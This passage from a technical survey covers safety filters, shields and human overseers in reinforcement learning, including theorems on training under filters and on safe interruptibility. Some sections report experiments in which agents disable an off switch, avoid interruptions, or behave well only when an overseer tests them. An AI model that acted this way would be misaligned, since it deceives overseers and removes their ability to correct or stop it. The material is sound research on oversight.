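A is the most that a single action can change the expected total relative to the policy's usual choice. δ is the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's action probabilities with and without the filter, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the filter barely alters any action, the loss is small. But one drastic override makes δ large, even in a state the agent almost never visits. The formula is very loose. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100, but the formula limits the loss to less than 100 only if δ is under about 0.00005.

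How often an overseer intervenes depends on its own caution as well as on the policy. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a policy to move a cart while balancing a pole. A shield allowed each action only if a backup policy could still steady the pole afterwards. In runs as long as those in training, the learned policy was perfectly safe without the shield but covered less distance with it, because the shield overrode harmless actions. With a weaker backup that could hold the pole steady but not recover from a larger tilt, the cart barely moved.

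When Bastani made the runs five times longer, the learned policy spent almost no time in safe states without the shield, but stayed safe throughout with it.

Even frequent overrides can be harmless if they leave the agent in states like those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues tested their braking filter on a real robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and fed a model face with a fork. Without the filter, the arm broke a safety limit in every run, so an effective filter had to intervene every time. Yet the arm completed 80% of its tasks with the filter and 79% without it. On the sorting task, it succeeded in 77% of runs with no filter, 80% with the braking filter, and 43% with a filter that pushed it off its path.

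Stopping works best when the hazard soon goes away. Jin and colleagues also tried a grid with a gate that stayed shut until the third step. The simple "stop" shield had left the agent stranded in front of the obstacles, but here it made the agent wait at the gate, and the agent went through as soon as the gate opened. This was the fastest route. An agent retrained in the new grid had learned a slower, 13-step detour, which would have been better only if the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later.

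When the hazard stays put, the agent has to work from unfamiliar positions, and the breadth of its training becomes important. Huang and colleagues placed an obstacle on the direct path of a real arm and compared two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All the policies learned from 200 demonstrations per task, with no filter in training. The table shows how many of 20 runs completed the task:

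| Model and task | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary demonstrations, filter | Varied demonstrations, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| π0.5, close drawer | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 14 | 8 | 14 |

The filter prevented the arm from hitting the obstacle, which it had done in every run without the filter, including those where it finished the task. Adding the filter only at deployment nearly eliminated π0.5's successes and reduced GR00T's on the drawer task, but made almost no difference to GR00T on the sponge task. An overseer added at deployment can therefore affect two policies very differently, even when both learned from the same demonstrations.

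For the last column, people demonstrated the tasks along curved and sideways routes, with no obstacle to avoid. The varied routes covered more of the positions the filter might push the arm into. With the filter on, policies trained on these demonstrations finished at least as many runs as policies trained on ordinary demonstrations did without it. The filter was still needed to prevent collisions. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for π0.5 on the sponge task, the arm hit familiar obstacles in 20% of runs and unfamiliar ones in half.

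## Does training with the overseer in place remove the shift?

If an overseer is added only at deployment, the policy has been trained without any overrides. Training the policy under the same overseer fixes this and, under ideal conditions, completely removes the shift between training and deployment. The argument for this treats the overseer as part of the environment.

### The filtered environment

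Suppose an automatic filter always gives the same response to the same proposal in the same state. Write φ(s, a) for the action it executes when the policy proposes a in state s, so that φ(s, a) = a whenever the filter lets the proposal through. The chance of reaching state s′ and the reward are then

T_φ(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

where T and r describe the original environment. The new functions T_φ and r_φ define the filtered environment. In it, an override is an ordinary consequence of proposing a certain action, much as a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is.

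*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into lava, the overseer cancels the move, leaves the agent on its square and gives it a large penalty. The agent is not told whether a person or the grid caused this.

If neither the filter nor the world changes after training, T_φ and r_φ are the same in training and at deployment. Reinforcement learning keeps collecting data with the current policy, so by the end of training the policy is visiting the states it will visit at deployment, apart from the effects of any random exploration. It may still trigger overrides, but it has been trained in the states that follow them.

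Suppose a robot has to make a single choice. Crossing a work area is worth 10 points but is unsafe. A short corridor is worth 7, a long corridor 4, and waiting 2. The filter replaces the crossing with waiting. A policy trained without the filter proposes the crossing, so it scores 2 once the filter is on. A policy trained with the filter learns that proposing the crossing earns 2 and proposing the short corridor earns 7, so it chooses the short corridor, the highest-scoring safe option.

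### The theorem

Oh and colleagues prove that this result holds generally if the filter is perfect. Their definition starts from the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, written Ω here. A car that is moving too fast to stop before a wall is already outside Ω, even though it hasn't crashed. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to another state in Ω. For every state s in Ω, a perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

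φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a, and φ(s, a) = a if a is safe

The second condition means that the filter intervenes only when it must.

With such a filter, the agent never leaves Ω during training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries. Any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems with fixed probabilities, bounded rewards and discounted future rewards also converges in the filtered environment. The theorem's third part concerns performance. Let V be the expected discounted total reward, and suppose training produces a policy π within ε of the best possible score in the filtered environment:

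V_φ(π, s) ≥ max V_φ(s) − ε

Then π, run through the same filter in the original environment, satisfies

V(π with φ, s) ≥ V_safe(s) − ε

for every state s in Ω, where V_safe(s) is the best score any always-safe policy can achieve from s. As training reduces ε towards zero, the filter costs nothing compared with the best safe policy.

The proof relies on the two conditions that every executed action is safe and that the policy can get any safe action executed by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action. The filter's choice of substitute doesn't affect the optimum, although it can affect training. In the example, a fully trained policy would still score 7 even if waiting were worth −100.

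Oh and colleagues describe the task policy as "entirely agnostic to the safety filter", meaning that it needs no description of the filter and no penalty for being overridden. Its actions must still pass through the filter during training, and the theorem does not cover adding the filter later to a policy trained without it.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in Ω, that the environment and filter stay fixed over time, and that the filter's response depends only on the current state and proposal. Deployment must keep the same filter. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also concludes that a shield used in this way has to stay on, because the safety guarantee covers the filtered action, not the policy alone. Convergence still depends on the algorithm's usual conditions, such as enough exploration, and the theorem doesn't cover how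 long it takes.

### Tests of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

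One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe stop. It had no violations in any training run. A second filter used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either comparison method. One of those methods ended the run after a violation, and the other limited the expected number.

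Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final scores of the comparison methods. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter gave the highest score and the fastest learning, probably because it prevented the wall collisions that fast driving causes during exploration. But nobody knows the best possible safe score on these tasks, so the experiments can't show how close the policies came to it.

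Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, included a problem whose best safe controller can be calculated. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between −1 and 1, but its reward increases towards −2 and 2. The best safe policy therefore goes as near to the limit as it can without crossing it. The learned versions are averages over three seeds, for runs that start where safety is possible:

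| Filter | When the policy used it | Score | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (best safe controller) | n/a | −219.4 | 100% |
| Built from the true safety limits | Training and deployment | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned | Training and deployment | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned | Deployment only | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Simplified model, strict setting | Training and deployment | −241.4 | 99.95% |
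| Simplified model, loose setting | Training and deployment | −187.5 | 0% |

The policy trained with a nearly ideal filter came within 0.03 points of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The learned filter lowered the score by about another point when the policy trained with it, and by 11 points when the policy used it only at deployment. On a simulated car task, leaving the filter out of policy training cut the score from 19.2 to 9.0, though the lower figure varied widely between seeds.

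Zhang and colleagues also tested runs that start outside Ω, where a perfect filter isn't defined because no action is safe. Their learned filter favours the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. In the 350 test runs on the line where a violation was unavoidable, the point overshot the limit by 0.15 on average, the same as under the best controller.

### Learning to cooperate with the filter

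*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two-player games, proving that if both players train to equilibrium under perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. The experiments used simulated four-legged robots on a field 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tried to reach the opponent's line first, and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

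The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then fixed the filter and trained the game policies inside it. For comparison, they trained policies with four other safety methods and tested each with and without the same filter at deployment. A second game had one attacker and one defender. The table gives average win rates in a tournament among all nine versions, with five seeds each:

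| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends after a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Penalty that adjusts itself | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
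| Trained inside the filter | n/a | 76.5% | n/a | 77.5% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter late changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to 22 points. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

Training inside the filter also improved safety in the second game. Policies trained this way avoided violations in 87.9% of runs, compared with 69% to 77% for those given the same filter late. The filter is learned and makes mistakes, so a policy that relies on it less often is probably affected by fewer of them. In the symmetric game the difference was small, and one late-filtered method was slightly safer, at 91.5% against 90.0%.

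The policies trained inside the filter were also harder to exploit in the symmetric game. Their most successful opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. On real hardware, the robot achieved its objective in seven of ten trials as attacker and seven of ten as defender against a person. The other methods ran without a filter in those trials, so their results don't show the effect of adding one late.

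### Filters that are too strict

A filter that blocks some safe actions violates the second condition for a perfect filter, and the trained policy can then do no better than the best policy the filter permits. Suppose the filter in the corridor example also blocks the short corridor throughout training and deployment. There is no shift, but the policy learns to take the long corridor and scores 4 instead of 7.

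The strict simplified filter on the line had the same drawback. It ignored the limit on acceleration, and a policy trained with it scored 22 points below the best safe controller. Loosening the filter raised the score above that controller's, but only because the point left the permitted zone in every run. Changing one setting therefore couldn't make up for the filter's wrong model.

A strict filter need not reduce reward much if the agent has other ways to complete the task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery grid beside lava. One shield allowed actions with at most a 1% risk of eventually reaching lava, and another allowed at most 0.1%. Agents trained with either shield earned high rewards early on, apparently because they could keep away from the lava and still reach the goal.

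An overseer with imperfect knowledge can avoid blocking the best action by allowing a margin for error. Suppose its estimate of each action's long-term value is wrong by at most β. Under Abel and colleagues' rule, the overseer blocks an action only if that action's estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action's estimate can be at most β too low and another's at most β too high, so the overseer never blocks the best action. Any action it allows has a true value at most 4β below the best action's.

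For example, if β = 5 and the best action is worth 100, every permitted action is worth at least 80. The rule blocks all catastrophic actions only if each is worth less than the best action by more than 4β, so a less accurate overseer can guarantee protection only against larger losses.

### Overseers that change

Human overseers don't fit the definition of φ well, because their responses depend on more than the current state and proposal. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) models people who supervise a robot while doing another task. In the model, the chance that a person intervenes depends on their trust in the robot and their engagement in the other task. Trust falls after the robot fails or the person has to intervene, and rises when the robot asks for help. The same proposal in the same state may therefore get a different response later in the day.

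*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that learning from takeovers works well only when people intervene consistently, and that they react to the agent's mistakes with a delay. An override may therefore be a response to a state the car has already left.

People also differ in how often they intervene. In *I3L* (2026), three operators corrected a robot arm as it learned to hang mugs. In the first round, their intervention shares were 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4%. After three rounds, the cumulative shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. These falls could reflect better policies, more lenient operators or both. Because operators differ, a policy trained with one may face a different filtered environment when another takes over.

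Changes to the overseer during training are less serious, because the policy can still adapt. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter and policy together, holding the filter fixed during each policy update. They later trained a new policy with the finished filter, and it scored similarly to the first (−221.1 versus −220.6 on the line task, and 18.5 versus 19.2 on the car task).

Updating the overseer after training can bring the shift back. Suppose the corridor policy has learned to take the short corridor, and the developer then tightens the filter so that it replaces this choice with waiting. The policy still proposes the short corridor, but its score falls by 5 points to 2. Retraining would raise the score to 4, so 2 of the lost points come from the mismatch between the rule and the policy, and the other 3 come from the stricter rule.

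A developer can limit the risk by first running the new overseer in the background while the old one stays in control. The q × R bound for a late overseer then also covers the switch, where q is now the share of runs in which the two overseers would have executed different actions at least once. The bound is harder to apply to human overseers, because a rested operator's decisions may not predict a tired one's.

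Another option is to vary the overseer during training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes training a shielded agent over many episodes in environments with different unknown quantities, which the shield must infer. The agent can then learn how the shield responds across those environments.

### Rules that depend on history

Some overseers limit total risk instead of forbidding all risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a perfect filter impossible. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in either of two rooms. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly causes an accident, and the overall accident limit is 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in just one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both has an accident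 every time.

In any one run, the shield observes only one room and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, some policies exceed the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. No shield can therefore guarantee safety without interfering with at least one acceptable policy, so Oh and colleagues' result doesn't apply. Requiring zero risk would avoid the problem, but in an uncertain environment the shield may then block most actions.

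Heck and colleagues also describe a case where the shield should allow an action only if the agent took a safer one earlier. For a policy that sees only its current position, the same proposal then works in some runs and fails in others. The rule that ends a desktop agent's run after three refusals creates a similar dependence on the past.

If the agent's state includes the overseer's memory, such as the risk already taken or the number of refusals so far, φ again depends only on the current state and proposal. The policy can use this information only if it has access to it. The controller in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, for example, receives its past observations and actions as input. Expanding the state restores a fixed filtered environment, but doesn't remove the conflict between safety and permissiveness that Heck and colleagues identified.

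### When the world changes

The filtered environment also changes if φ stays the same but the world responds differently to actions. The policy then reaches different states, and the filter may intervene more often. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues tested this in *Learning When to Act* (2026), using policies trained under a filter to keep simulated systems stable. The policies also chose how long to wait before each new control command. If the filter predicted a dangerous state, it substituted a standard controller's command and the shortest waiting time.

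In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the filter overrode 0.04% of steps under normal conditions. Reducing the mass by 30%, without retraining the policy or adjusting the filter, raised overrides to 13.91%. The system stayed stable, but the average time between commands fell by 37%, to 0.2 seconds. Increasing the mass by 30% caused no such drop, and the filter never overrode a simulated drone under either change. The effect of a change in the world therefore depends strongly on the task.

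Training on masses that varied by up to 40% removed the problem for the cart with almost no loss of normal performance. This worked because the developers knew which quantity might change. The filter may also become less reliable, since its predictions come from a model of the original world. Some shields update their rules as conditions change, including those in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) and *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These updates can keep the shield accurate, but the policy must then handle changes in both the overseer and the world.

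## What does an agent learn from an action that was overridden?

Reinforcement learning uses a record of each step, which usually holds the state, an action, the reward and the next state. After an override, the developer has to choose whether to store the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed. This choice affects whether the agent learns to work within the overseer's limits, ignore them or avoid situations where they apply.

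### Recording an overridden step

Take the robot that can cross a work area for 10 points, use a short corridor for 7 or wait for 2. It proposes to cross, and the filter makes it wait. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four ways to record such a step, all with the real next state and the reward for the executed action:

| What the developer stores | Record | What the robot can learn |
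|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Crossing earned 2 | Proposing to cross is a poor choice under this filter |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Crossing earned 2 minus the penalty | Proposing to cross is worse than proposing to wait |
| Executed action | Waiting earned 2 | Waiting is worth 2; nothing new about crossing |
| Both | Crossing earned 2 minus the penalty, and waiting earned 2 | The value of waiting, and a reason not to propose crossing |

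Of the 21 general methods the paper compares, nine store the proposed action, six add a penalty and two store the executed action. If a shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses among discrete options, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is no overridden action to learn from.

Storing the executed action records the environment accurately, because waiting did earn 2. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that their current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, make an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse, which works only if the current policy picked the stored actions.

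Suppose the robot currently proposes crossing 50% of the time, the short corridor 30% and waiting 20%. With the filter on, its average score is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.5

Crossing and waiting each fall 1.5 points short of the average, and the short corridor beats it by 3.5. A basic on-policy update changes the robot's preference for each action in proportion to how often the action appears in the records, multiplied by this difference:

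| Stored action | Crossing | Short corridor | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.75 | +1.05 | −0.30 |
| Executed | 0 | +1.05 | −1.05 |

When the update uses the executed actions, it counts the poor results of crossing against waiting. The robot still learns to prefer the short corridor, but crossing becomes more likely relative to waiting, even though both earn the same reward.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to compare ways of combining learning with a safety filter. On a pendulum task, storing the executed action did no harm with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. PPO agents trained this way averaged a return of 850.7 and triggered an average of 27.7 interventions, compared with 987.8 and none under another setting. PPO also stores the probability that its policy gave to the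 recorded action. An executed action that the policy would almost never have chosen can distort the update further.

### Action aliasing

Storing the proposal causes a different problem when actions are continuous. Suppose a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, and a filter clips anything outside that range. Proposals of 1.2 and 3.0 both become 1, so they have the same effect and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

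Suppose the overseer replaces any command above 1 with 1, and executing a command b earns −(b − 0.4)², so the best command is 0.4. If the policy proposes 0.9, a slightly smaller command would earn more, so the learning algorithm lowers the proposal. If the policy proposes 1.2, the overseer executes 1 instead, which earns −0.36. Proposing 1.1 or 1.3 would earn the same, so nothing pushes the policy back towards 0.4.

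Many algorithms use a critic, a learned estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state, and adjust the policy to increase that estimate. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate critic is flat across aliased actions, which are actions the overseer replaces with the same action. An inaccurate critic may still have a slope there, which can by chance help the policy move away from those actions.

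Random variation in the proposals can help too. If the proposals are normally distributed around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about a quarter of them fall below 1, and the algorithm can learn that smaller commands do better. If they are centred on 3.0, almost none fall below 1.

With two motors, the filter may hide only part of the information. It changes the proposals (1.2, 0.5) and (3.0, 0.5) to the same action, (1, 0.5), so the algorithm can still improve the second command but not the first. When both commands are out of range, the algorithm can't improve either one.

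### How correction penalties help

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

w · (a − b)²

Here a is the proposed action, b is the executed action and w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 1.2 and 4 for a proposal of 3.0. The two proposals no longer receive the same reward, and the penalty pushes the agent back towards the permitted range more strongly the further its proposal is outside that range. A fixed penalty for every override would make unsafe proposals worse than safe ones, but 1.2 and 3.0 would still receive the same reward.

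In principle, the penalty doesn't have to change the best behaviour. If the filter lets every safe action through, the policy can propose the substitute action itself and earn the same reward with no penalty. But a policy with random variation is penalised for working near a limit. If its proposals are centred on a limit of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, half of them cross it and the average penalty is 0.045w per step. The penalty therefore favours proposals further from the limit, even if the best action is right at the limit.

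This may explain some of Markgraf and colleagues' results with A2C, an algorithm whose policies sample actions from a learned distribution. Penalties clearly improved its performance at balancing a pendulum and a drone, and slightly improved it at managing a building's energy use, but slightly worsened it on a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles.

### Is the filter part of the environment or part of the policy?

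In the filtered environment described earlier, the algorithm learns the filter's effects only from experience. A developer can instead treat the filter as the last stage of the policy. The critic then evaluates executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. By the chain rule, the effect of the proposal a on the estimated value Q is

dQ/da = dQ/db · db/da

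In the clipping example, an accurate critic has a slope of −1.2 at b = 1, so a smaller command would be better. But db/da is 0 outside the permitted range, because a small change in the proposal leaves the executed action at 1. The product of the two slopes is therefore 0, and the policy doesn't change.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy. For algorithms like A2C, which use stochastic policies and estimate only the values of states, the training updates are also identical. For algorithms with deterministic policies, aliasing always blocks the update if the filter is part of the policy, but if the filter is part of the environment, whether the update is blocked depends on how accurate the critic is. In tests with one such algorithm, TD3, treating the filter as part of the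 environment gave clearly better results on three of four tasks, and several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't solve the problem when the filter is part of the policy, because db/da is still 0. The developer can instead add the squared correction to the policy's training objective, which pulls unsafe proposals back to the edge of the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues also propose a second critic that predicts future penalties from the proposed action, which can move the policy further inside the safe range. With the better of the two remedies, the filter-in-policy approach matched or beat the environment approach with penalties on every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

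### When an agent should ignore overrides

The methods so far help an agent take overrides into account, but sometimes a developer wants the agent to learn as if they had not happened. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so that trip earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average (ignoring the time spent walking), so it learns to stay inside even though the developer wanted it to fetch boxes.

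Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best with no further interruptions. Such an agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Their approach treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, as if the agent itself had chosen the executed action.

Langlois and Everitt generalise this idea in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and adds a function

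P(b | π, s)

for the probability that action b is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, whereas the overseer's response O(b | s, a) in the earlier formula depended only on the current state and proposal. It can therefore describe an overseer that tests the agent in a simulation before it lets the agent act.

### How the learning rule determines the response

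Several common algorithms keep a table of values Q(s, b), one for each action in each state. After the agent executes b in state s, earns reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, b) towards

r + γ · (value of s′)

where γ is the discount factor. The algorithms differ in how they calculate the value of s′:

| Algorithm | Value of the next state | Overrides taken into account |
|---|---|---|
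| Q-learning | Highest Q(s′, a) over all actions | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(s′, b′), where b′ is the action executed next | Future ones |
| Direct reward maximisation | No table; compares the total rewards of whole policies | Current and future ones |

In Q-learning, overrides change how often the agent tries each action, but the reward and next state s′ still come from the executed action. The update uses the highest value in s′, as if the agent will be free to take the best action there. The equation that the table has to satisfy therefore doesn't include the overseer, and the table converges to the values for an environment without overrides. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it reaches the same values because its policy gradually settles on the highest-valued action in each state. So whether an algorithm is on-policy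 or off-policy doesn't determine whether it ignores overrides.

Empirical Sarsa updates its values using the next executed action, so they fall in states where it expects harmful overrides. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can earn 1 per step by repeatedly passing through a state where a person may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by staying away. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and the second 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the first option is worth less than 1.75, so empirical Sarsa learns to stay away. However, it still chooses its current action as if nobody would override it. It may never settle on a policy, because for some overseers no policy satisfies its equations.

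Direct reward maximisation has neither limitation. Evolution strategies, for example, try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, whatever the reason. If a policy scores well because it rarely triggers overrides, the method selects it.

These results depend on which action the developer stores. If the developer stores the proposed action instead of the executed one, overrides become part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to take them into account. Q-learning also learns to account for overrides if the developer stores executed actions but calculates the value of s′ using only the actions a shield would allow there. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends this approach when a shield removes unsafe actions in advance.

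The convergence proofs cover only algorithms that keep a separate value for every state and action, not neural networks. They also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible if the overseer always blocks some of them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep the probability of an interruption below 1 during learning and let it rise gradually. One of their schedules allows a probability of 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, which is 90% on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th. Such a schedule would be unacceptable for an overseer that has to prevent fatal accidents, because the overseer would sometimes have to let the dangerous action through.

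Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their modified version, Safe Sarsa, works like virtual Sarsa. They also construct an agent that is safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments, though no computer could run it. They leave open whether methods that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible.

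### Testing the four algorithms

Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms in an environment with three states. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the simulated task earns 0 points and completing the real one earns 2. In either task, the agent can earn 1 more point by exploiting a flaw. If the agent enters the real task, the overseer tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

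They trained each algorithm 100 times, and each learned the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment:

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa: choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa: choose the simulated task and exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies: choose the real task and behave well only when tested | 2.7 |
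| For comparison: choose the real task and never exploit the flaw | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least reward because the overseer kept aborting their runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that these may still be the most desirable agents, because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious. Evolution strategies earned the most with a policy that deceived the overseer. The method selected this policy because it had the highest total reward, although nobody had rewarded deception itself.

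Another experiment used a small grid where a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled the off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it. There were 15 runs, and some of those with virtual Sarsa switched between the two strategies, probably because the fixed learning rate made training unstable.

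Another grid contained a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random. Here the results were reversed. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because they ignore all changes to their actions, including those caused by damage to themselves. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky.

### The cost of indifference

An agent that ignores overrides has no incentive to resist them, but it makes plans that the overseer won't let it carry out. Suppose the filter lets the robot cross the work area often enough in training for Q-learning to estimate correctly that crossing is worth 10. If the filter blocks every crossing at deployment, the robot scores 2 instead of 7, no better than one trained without the filter.

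Q-learning can learn the best action in the states where overrides leave the agent, as long as the agent visits those states often enough. But that action is best only if no further override follows, so even with this training, the agent may repeatedly move toward a forbidden zone and be turned back at its edge.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) re-examine the modified-action model and conclude that ignoring knowledge of how overrides work is generally suboptimal. An agent's indifference to overrides therefore depends on how it learns, and a different algorithm in the same environment may learn to avoid them. They also find that the kind of diagram Langlois and Everitt used to analyse incentives is reliable only under certain conditions, one of which is that the rules governing the rest of the system don't adapt to one another or to the agent's policy. A human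 overseer who becomes stricter after watching the agent would seem to violate this condition.

A developer can choose which action to record for each kind of override. For an off switch, the developer could record the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the interruption. For a collision filter, the developer could record the proposed action, so that the agent learns to plan around the filter. The second approach is also the right one for the whisky grid. But Langlois and Everitt point out that an override can become part of the environment in this way only if it depends on the policy's behaviour in the current state. The overseer in the three-state experiment doesn't meet this condition, because it decides what to do in the real task by testing the policy in the simulation.

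Correction penalties give the agent a further reason to avoid overrides. If a filter checks every action equally well, the agent can avoid the penalty only by proposing actions the filter accepts. If the overseer misses some states, the agent may also earn more reward by moving to them. A penalty that works well with a reliable collision filter could therefore be a poor choice when the overseer is a human with an off switch.

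### Learning only to avoid interventions

Some methods use interventions as the only training signal, with no reward for the task itself. The agent receives −1 when a person stops it and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that this often leaves the task underspecified.

Let d(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let c(s, a) be the probability that the person intervenes. The policy's intervention rate is

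Σ d(s, a) · c(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. The possible values of d form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and the policies with the lowest intervention rate lie at a corner, along an edge or across a whole face. If an expert stops every action that differs from their own, only the expert's behaviour minimises the rate. If the expert stops only one dangerous action in one state, many policies do, including useless ones.

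In a simulated lunar landing, for example, the overseer intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that learns only to avoid interventions, kept the craft away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy, π₀, that already has some skill at the task. It maximises the expected value of

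Σₜ γᵗ · [−c(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ))]

where D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of π₀, and ω sets how much this matters. When ω is very small, the agent first minimises interventions and then uses π₀ to choose among the policies that remain. In the lunar landing, RIFT learned to land. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than π₀.

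The experiments compared RIFT and RLIF on several simulated control tasks, with trained policies in place of human experts. The simulated expert intervened when an action was worse than its own by more than a set threshold. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF, especially when π₀ was good and when the threshold was high, so that interventions carried little information about the task. It also coped better when interventions came a few steps late. RLIF did well when the expert intervened over small mistakes, since avoiding interventions then required nearly expert behaviour.

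RIFT can't supply information that is missing from both the interventions and π₀. When Pronovost and colleagues trained π₀ on the intervention signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half its runs, and further training with RIFT made no meaningful difference.

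## What happens when the overseer is removed after training?

Developers may want to train an agent with an overseer and then deploy it alone. The overseer may need more computing power than the deployed robot has, or it may block so many harmless actions that the agent does better without it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that developers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, though keeping it on is particularly useful if that policy has no safety guarantee.

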